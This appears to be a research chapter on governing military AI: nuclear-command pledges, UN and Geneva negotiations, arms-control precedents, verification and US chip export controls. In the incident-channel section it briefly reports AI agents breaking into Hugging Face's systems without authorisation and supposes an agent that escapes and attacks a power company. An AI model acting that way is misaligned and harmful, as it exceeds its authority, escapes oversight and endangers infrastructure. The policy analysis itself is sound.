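Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 (United States Congress, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three such safeguards: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. The last applies after the president has decided, so a program that persuaded a president to launch would not breach it.

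The section on nuclear AI in the FY2025 NDAA consists of a "sense of Congress", which records an opinion, and a statement of policy. It sets no penalty, withholds no money and requires no report. Its first half recommends AI for early warning networks, planning and models of how warheads work. Encode's statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* also describes the section as allowing AI in early warning while a person gives the final authorisation. Encode is an advocacy group that helped to draft the section. A Pentagon official could therefore cite the law as a reason to adopt such software sooner.

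In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House proposed a stricter rule that would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Auditors could have checked compliance by tracing the money. Congress did not pass the bill, and the Arms Control Association's summary of American commitments, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no statute after section 1638.

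### The General Assembly's votes

In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The operative text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on it and two broader resolutions on the same day. The vote tallies come from the United Nations, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

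| Subject | Body and date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command | General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Military AI in general | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The nine votes against the nuclear resolution came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, which means China was among the 44 countries that abstained.

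France, Britain and the United States voted against a demand that looks much like their own pledge. The text may explain part of this. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence tend to resist such language. It also covers whole command systems, not just the steps critical to a decision. A vote against it is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to automate a launch, and better evidence that it doesn't want other states to set the terms.

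The resolution is not binding. RSIS sees it as a platform for further talks, while the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) says that rivalry and the divide between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states limit it.

### Reviews and summits on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 comes closer than any of the nuclear promises to a rule that could delay a programme. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A panel of senior officials must approve a new kind of autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and again before troops receive it. The directive exempts several kinds of system from this review, including supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy defence secretary can also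 waive the review for urgent military need.

The best-documented example of the influence of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a change to the wording of a notice to companies. In 2019 the US Army asked for ideas for ATLAS, software to help tank crews find and aim at targets. After journalists described it as a step towards killer robots, the Army revised the notice to say that the directive still applied. The Army did not announce any change to the design, which was already meant to leave the decision to fire to the crew.

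Defence acts passed in 2023 and 2024 require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But the Pentagon can still rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The review is meant to prevent haste, but officials can already skip it if the need is urgent. An official who believes a rival is about to pull ahead could use that belief to justify skipping it.

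The international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, ask for less. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries including the United States and China endorsed a call for responsible use. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with a clause on human control of nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while adversaries did not.

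The United States also wrote a political declaration on military AI in 2023. The first version included the promise about nuclear decisions, but the version that dozens of countries later endorsed left it out.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 with elements for a future agreement, but did not settle whether that agreement would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn these elements into a protocol that would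 ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The convention's review conference began on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, and more than 100 states wanted binding rules. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the experts will also recommend whether the accord should become a binding protocol.

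Parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. American and Russian diplomats have argued for years that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, both countries oppose new rules because they want more freedom to develop these weapons. Both accounts can be true, since a government that wants that freedom has good reason to consider existing law sufficient.

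Ukraine either supported a binding protocol or was willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Few countries have a stronger military reason to want autonomous drones. Ukraine's position suggests that urgent military need doesn't always lead a government to reject rules, though Ukraine may have expected Russia to block the protocol and so supported it without expecting it to restrict its own weapons.

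Other states could negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons, up from 156 the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia, which is not bound by it.

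### Programmes that a rule stopped

The clearest case under the CCW concerns lasers. In 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser meant to disable enemy optics but also able to blind anyone looking through them. That September the Pentagon adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the programme. The parties to the convention agreed to ban blinding lasers the same month. The same campaign against the weapon probably led to both the ban and the cancellation, so the ban alone doesn't explain why the programme ended.

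Blinding lasers were also easy to give up. Soldiers feared being blinded themselves, and armies had other ways to attack a tank's sights. But an autonomous drone can keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link, which armies badly want and can't easily achieve otherwise.

Nobody has published a comparable case for AI in nuclear command. The pledges forbid an automated launch system that the United States was not building, as the reaction to McGuire's suggestion shows. China may not have been building one either. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, which found no requests concerning AI for nuclear decisions. Public requests would probably omit the most secret projects, but the result fits the tight control that China's leaders are known to keep over their weapons.

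The American promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons blocks no project today, but it may slow one later. If a president wanted a dead hand, officials would have to explain why the country was breaking its promise, and opponents in Congress could quote section 1638. This might delay the project by months, or longer if the allies that made the same promise objected. The promise would matter much less if the programme were secret.

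Rules can also make states hurry to act before the rules take effect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to pause nuclear tests from 31 October 1958. In the seven weeks before that date, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada. If the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons produced a treaty that exempted existing weapons, militaries would have the same reason to field new ones before the deadline.

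### Limits on launch and limits on advice

Nearly every government that has spoken on the subject accepts a ban on automated launch. Limits on decision-support systems have far less backing, even though these systems are closer to being used. McGuire thinks that barring AI from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether would be "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to greatly help with warning and detection.

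The American pledge has not kept AI out of Strategic Command's work. In March 2026 its commander said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission and help it analyse vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not say AI was part of nuclear warning. But the command adopted AI while the pledge was in force, and apparently saw no conflict in doing so.

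Limits on AI's role in advice are harder to write than limits on its role in launch. Suppose a rule requires a person to check every report before the president sees a summary. If 500 reports arrived each hour in a crisis and each took two minutes to check, the command would need about 17 people checking all the time. If it had five, it could break the rule, delay the summary or check only some of the reports. The rule could instead require the command to keep a random sample of the reports the program rejected and show some of them to an officer. This would need fewer people but catch fewer mistakes.

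Several organisations have proposed rules of this second kind. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argued that none of the main initiatives adequately covered decision support. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggested technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed country to review how AI could cause its systems to fail. Unlike the existing pledges, a review that engineers had to complete before installing a program would certainly affect the pace. It could also speed up adoption later, if commanders had held back because nobody had checked the software.

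### A numerical limit that held

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows that two rivals can accept a limit and keep it for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union worried that a country with a nationwide missile defence could strike first and then shoot down whatever its enemy fired back. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. It also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

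The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union led the US Army to abandon a partly built missile defence site in Montana. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow within the treaty's limit. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The treaty's ban on defending the whole country and its limits on testing constrained the United States more than its cap of 100 interceptors, which probably did not hold the country back. The Americans finished their one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it because it cost a lot and would have protected little. After leaving the treaty, the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California by 2017, still fewer than the treaty had allowed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a looser reading of the treaty so that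 it could test space-based defences, but Congress made it keep to the strict one.

The treaty also didn't end the wider competition. Both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles through the 1970s, although one reason for doing so had been to overwhelm the other's defences.

Several conditions that helped the ABM Treaty are missing for military AI:

- **Visible equipment.** Satellites could count launchers and see large radars. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place the treaty did not allow, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. No satellite could find a forbidden line of code.
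- **Slow cheating.** A large radar takes years to build, so the other side would have time to respond. A military could remove the approval step from a drone with an overnight software update.
- **Two parties.** Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more could build autonomous drones.
- **Doubt about the technology.** Neither superpower had a missile defence that worked well against a large attack. Many officials believe that AI already works well enough to be worth having.

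Because such agreements are difficult to check, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states manage the risks by imposing limits on themselves. This makes sense for a system that endangers its owner. The United States is safer without a program that could launch missiles by mistake, whatever Russia does, so it doesn't need to inspect Russian computers before deciding not to build one.

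Automated launch is the use of AI that most resembles missile defence in 1972, because both sides think it is dangerous and few officials want it. A formal agreement on it might well last, but it would change little in current programmes.

### Whether restraint helps a rival

People who oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons often argue that the rules would bind only those who obey them. Obeying could put an army at a disadvantage when its communications are jammed. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 80 of an army's 100 drones. Only 20 can attack if a person must approve each strike, but all 100 can if the drones may choose their own targets. Even if half of the 100 choose wrongly, the army hits 50 right targets instead of 20. It also hits 50 wrong ones, which might be civilians or its own troops.

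The army that follows the rule is worse off in that battle, so an official who knows this has a reason to refuse the rule. The argument weakens if the software makes more mistakes. If the drones chose correctly only one time in five, the second army would hit the same 20 correct targets as the first, plus 80 wrong ones.

The argument is much weaker for nuclear launch. A state that promises not to automate its launches gives up whatever leverage an automated threat would bring, but the British experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz leave the size of that leverage uncertain. A government that mainly wants to deter an attack, and whose submarines would survive one, loses very little by leaving such threats to other states. Automating its own launches also would not make a rival's automated threat less dangerous.

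Supporters of shared rules reply that much of the pressure to hurry comes from expecting the other side to hurry, as in Jervis's stag hunt. A rule that both states trusted would weaken that expectation, and neither would lose by obeying it. This argument applies well to purchases that a state makes only out of fear. It applies less well when an army wants drones because they are helping it win a current war, or when a command wants software because it is short of staff. Those reasons would remain even if every rival obeyed the rule.

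Current pledges of human control do little to build trust between rivals. By Kydd's reasoning, a concession reassures a suspicious rival only if an aggressive state would be reluctant to make it. Almost any state, aggressive or not, can promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch, because its leader wants to make that decision anyway. A promise to delay a useful targeting program until it had passed a published test would require a greater sacrifice, so a rival would learn more from seeing the promise kept.

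The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on autonomous weapons could provide some of the missing evidence on speed. If they included the dates each weapon entered and left review, readers could see how long the directive delays a programme and whether reviews got shorter after Hegseth told staff in January 2026 that speed wins.

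## Whether information, talks and export controls slow the race

A government that wants a rival to slow down can try to change what the rival believes, through inspections, shared data and talks, or limit what it can build, for instance by refusing to sell it parts. These methods can conflict, because a state that loses access to foreign chips may build less this year but become more afraid of falling behind. The best recent record of rivals correcting each other's estimates comes from New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces. The main attempt to limit a rival's AI is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China.

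### What New START told each side

New START took effect in February 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites had ended fears of a missile gap because launch sites are large enough to photograph from space, but a photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. If a rival has 100 missiles that can each carry up to four warheads, the photographs are consistent with any total from 100 to 400, and a cautious planner will assume 400.

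New START narrowed that range. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each country declared twice a year how many warheads it had deployed in total and how many were on the missiles at each base. Each also told the other when a missile moved or went in or out of service. In a "Type One" inspection, the hosts declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at a base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, provided the inspectors could still count them.

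Each country could check up to ten missiles a year this way. If Russia had hidden extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten random counts would have had an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had cheated on only one missile in 20, the chance would have been 40 per cent. So the inspections were best at catching large-scale cheating, which matters most to the other side's planners.

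Before the pandemic, the United States and Russia each made 18 inspection visits a year under New START, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023, when it declared that it was suspending the treaty, and the United States began withholding its own over the next few months. Most of the information sharing had therefore stopped nearly three years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry ended the treaty's caps on weapons, along with inspection and data-sharing procedures that the two countries could have restarted without negotiating new ones.

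### Planning without the data

American estimates became less precise once Russia stopped sharing data. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. For 2024, the U.S. State Department was confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit, but thought Russia may have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The department admitted that data and inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. This uncertainty is minor compared with the errors of the missile gap, but analysts still had a fairly recent Russian count to work from, and that count becomes less useful every year.

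The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* expects planners in Russia and the United States to rely more on worst-case assumptions. In the worst case, each country would face many more warheads than it does now, because both could add warheads to missiles they already own. The federation estimates that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could double its ICBM warheads from 400 to 800 and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Neither country would need to build new silos or submarines, which satellites could photograph.

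There is no clear public evidence that the missing data has sped up any programme. In July 2025 the United States set aside $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that it had converted to comply with New START, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. That date is less than a month after the treaty's expiry, so legislators were probably responding to the end of the treaty's limits rather than to a lack of information. A White House official had said in 2024 that the country might need more warheads if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. China, whose arsenal is growing, never joined New START.

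Data and inspections should slow a race when a state would otherwise overestimate its rival's capabilities. They could speed it up if they showed that the rival was ahead or, in some race models, that two hostile rivals were nearly level. Exposing a rival's weakness can also backfire. In October 1961 the American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had far more nuclear striking power than the Soviet Union. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

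The Kremlin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's main limits for another year, but without verification. That would have preserved the caps without the information that verification provides. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, then let the treaty lapse without accepting the offer. On 19 November 2026 he met Putin and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in their statement to limit arsenals or manage the risks. It also notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The omission may be a sign of flexibility, or it may only reflect how short the text was. Xi also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin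 Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

Such talks have a poor record. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

### Confidence-building measures for military AI

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, based on one that the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972. Their warships had been shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding, so the navies agreed on rules for close encounters, and their officers met every year to go over violations. The table lists this proposal with similar ones.

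| Measure | How it might slow a race | Nearest evidence | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters between autonomous craft | Fewer accidents that look like attacks | The naval agreement of 1972, for ships with crews | A state blames a software fault for a deliberate probe |
| Advance notice of tests | A test no longer looks like preparation for war | American and Russian notices of missile launches, under a 1988 agreement | The notice reveals a system the rival didn't know about |
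| Shared testing standards | Each side has less reason to think the other skips tests | American and Chinese plans to compare methods for advanced AI models | Better-tested weapons enter service sooner |
| Incident channel | A false report is corrected before anyone responds | The American–Chinese channel agreed in September 2026 | One dishonest alert discredits later ones |

Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of missile launches even though it had suspended New START. A modest measure can therefore survive when a more demanding one fails, probably because neither side gives up anything by warning the other of a test. Giving up nothing also limits how much such measures can slow the race. Advance notice of a drone swarm flight may prevent a panic, but the rival still won't know how good the swarm is or how many more are coming.

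Shared testing standards would come closer to slowing a race. If each of two militaries knew that the other tested every targeting program for six months, neither would need to skip tests to keep up. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives this some support, since participants tended to copy their opponent's last choice. But a convincing account of how a military tests a weapon also shows where the weapon fails. For example, if an army tells its rival that it tests drones against one type of jamming, the rival learns that other types may work better.

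No rival militaries are publicly known to exchange test results or advance notices for AI weapons. States do publish some of their own rules, such as the US directive on autonomous weapons. Rivals can read these rules but can't tell from them whether anyone follows them.

### The American–Chinese incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed on the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions later that year.

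The talks resumed in 2026, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model that people in government and industry regarded as a powerful cyberweapon. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

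Neither government said what would count as an incident, but experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested some possibilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without authorisation, as agents built on OpenAI's models had recently done to the company Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should quickly be told of any incident involving nuclear command.

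The channel would also depend on companies reporting accidents to their own governments, which can't warn a rival about accidents they don't know about. Triolo explained that each government would first have to make companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold with the other side and find technical staff to handle alerts.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting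 included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

The meeting produced an oral understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The two versions would allow very different weapons, since a drone strike on one truck is a military decision but hardly a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains either version. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according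 to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but that remark did not mention weapons. The understanding is unlikely to delay any programme unless it is put in writing.

An incident channel between governments could stop one false report from starting the sort of spiral that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe. Governments would learn little from it about who is ahead, so its effect on the pace of deployment is probably small. A report could even raise a rival's estimate of the reporting government's capabilities. If a government reports that one of its AI agents escaped and broke into a power company, the rival learns that the government has an agent capable of this.

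A communication channel also has to work when someone needs it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### What inspectors could check

New START's inspectors could count warheads without learning how they worked. Inspectors could also count the physical parts of military AI, but the most important part is software.

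| What to check | How an outsider might check it | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite photographs, power supply | Whether the work inside is civilian or military |
| Advanced chips | Sales records, visits to count them | Chips that a state smuggled in or made secretly |
| Tests | Advance notice, invited observers | Tests nobody announced, and changes made afterwards |
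| Human approval | Written procedures, records of who approved each strike | Whether operators really thought before approving |
| Software | Inspection of the computers in a weapon | What an update next week will do |

A data centre's power supply limits how much computing it can do. If each advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a site with a 100-megawatt supply can run about 70,000 of them. An analyst could therefore estimate the site's maximum computing power without entering the building. The Federation of American Scientists describes a related proposal for nuclear weapons, in which states would use satellites to monitor each other's launchers because they no longer trust one another enough to admit inspectors. Power supply is a less useful measure for programs that need little computing, including most software that fits in a drone.

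Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips in large data centres could store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check whether the snapshots matched the training the owner had declared. This could work for the largest models, because training them takes thousands of chips that inspectors could track. A military could avoid the check by adapting a finished model on a few untracked chips.

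Finished software might be checked in a similar way to covered warheads. A state could let observers watch a program take an agreed test and then record its "hash", a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Inspectors who later visited a drone base could compare hashes to confirm that a drone carried the tested program. But they would have to trust that the drone's computer reported the correct hash, and the owner could install a different program after they left. Every legitimate repair would also change the hash, so an army that fixed its software each week would need a new test each week or have to leave known faults in place.

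Verification could support an agreement on how much computing power a country has, or on which procedures it follows in peacetime. It can't yet show a rival that a particular weapon will still wait for human approval in a war. A promise to require that approval might even increase suspicion, because any new data centre or unexplained update could look like a violation that nobody can disprove.

### Chip controls since 2022

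In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Until then it had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. It gave military reasons, including the chips' use in weapons and planning software.

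The United States has both tightened and loosened the limits since then. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed slower chips for China that just met the rules. The department banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December Trump said China could buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received a share of the sales. China can therefore buy a chip, under licence, that the original rules would have barred.

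According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for sending advanced chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms could otherwise rent computing power remotely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

The controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power, though nobody knows by how much. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts estimate that China legally bought about a million H20 chips in 2024, so domestic production could not have replaced the imports. The research group Epoch AI surveyed large AI computing clusters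 in 2025 and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their computing power and China about 15 per cent. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and the controls explain only part of the difference because American companies also had more money to spend.

Smuggling also weakened the controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide to tell whether the controls were leaky or fairly successful.

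It is harder to show that the controls have slowed the Chinese military. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study, identified 97 AI chips that the PLA and its suppliers had ordered in public purchase records from 2020, nearly all of American design. These orders show that the PLA wanted American chips and that it may need very few. One server with eight H200s can run a model as large as DeepSeek's V3. If the PLA obtained 1 per cent of CNAS's middle estimate, and those chips were about as powerful as H200s, it could run 175 copies. Drones can use much weaker chips, which the controls on data-centre chips barely affect, as the American-made computer in Russia's V2U suggests.

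### Buying time and adding urgency

The argument for export controls is that they give the United States more time. If China's computing power would otherwise double every year, cutting it in half would set China back one year. Its companies would train their largest models later, and its military would wait longer for whatever those models made possible. The United States could use the year to test its own systems or to negotiate from a stronger position.

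The main argument against export controls is that China may respond by spending more on its own chip industry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this spending makes China's computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 2. The shortfall caused by the controls would disappear after about three years, and from then on China would have more computing power than it would have had without them. This result depends on whether China could sustain the faster growth.

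China has spent more on chips since 2022. In May 2024 it created a state investment fund for chips worth about $47 billion, larger than the two before it. But the first fund dates from 2014, and a 2015 industrial plan already aimed for much greater self-sufficiency. Chinese military writers were calling for urgency years before the controls. The controls therefore didn't create the fear or the programme, though they probably strengthened both. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of all-round containment and suppression. His remark was about more than chips, but if he believes it, he has a clear reason to distrust foreign suppliers.

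Low Chinese demand for the H200 is some of the best evidence for this. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was placing few orders as it tried to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If he is right on both points, China is giving up computing power now to depend less on the United States later. However, he was defending the policy, so he is not a neutral judge of how far behind China is.

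Controls can also encourage haste before they take effect. In the summer of 2023, Chinese companies expecting tighter rules reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly rushed to carry out nuclear tests in the weeks before the testing pause of 1958.

The time gained from export controls reduces danger only if the leading state uses it for caution. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treats the American lead as a reason to hurry. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither has proposed using any of the lead for slower testing. If the United States deploys just as fast and China hurries to catch up, the controls will have widened the gap and sped up the race.

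Export controls have probably slowed the training of large models in China, but they may have had little effect on the weapons the PLA fields. In the long term, they could either slow the race or speed it up. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by repeating CSET's studies of PLA journals and contracts for the years after 2022, to see whether calls for urgency became more common and orders for domestic chips rose.

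The controls also put pressure on the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". The first session of the AI dialogue took place as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That made it easier to arrange, because the officials were already meeting, but a quarrel over chips or tariffs could also end the dialogue. China did something similar in 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear stability because of American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan.
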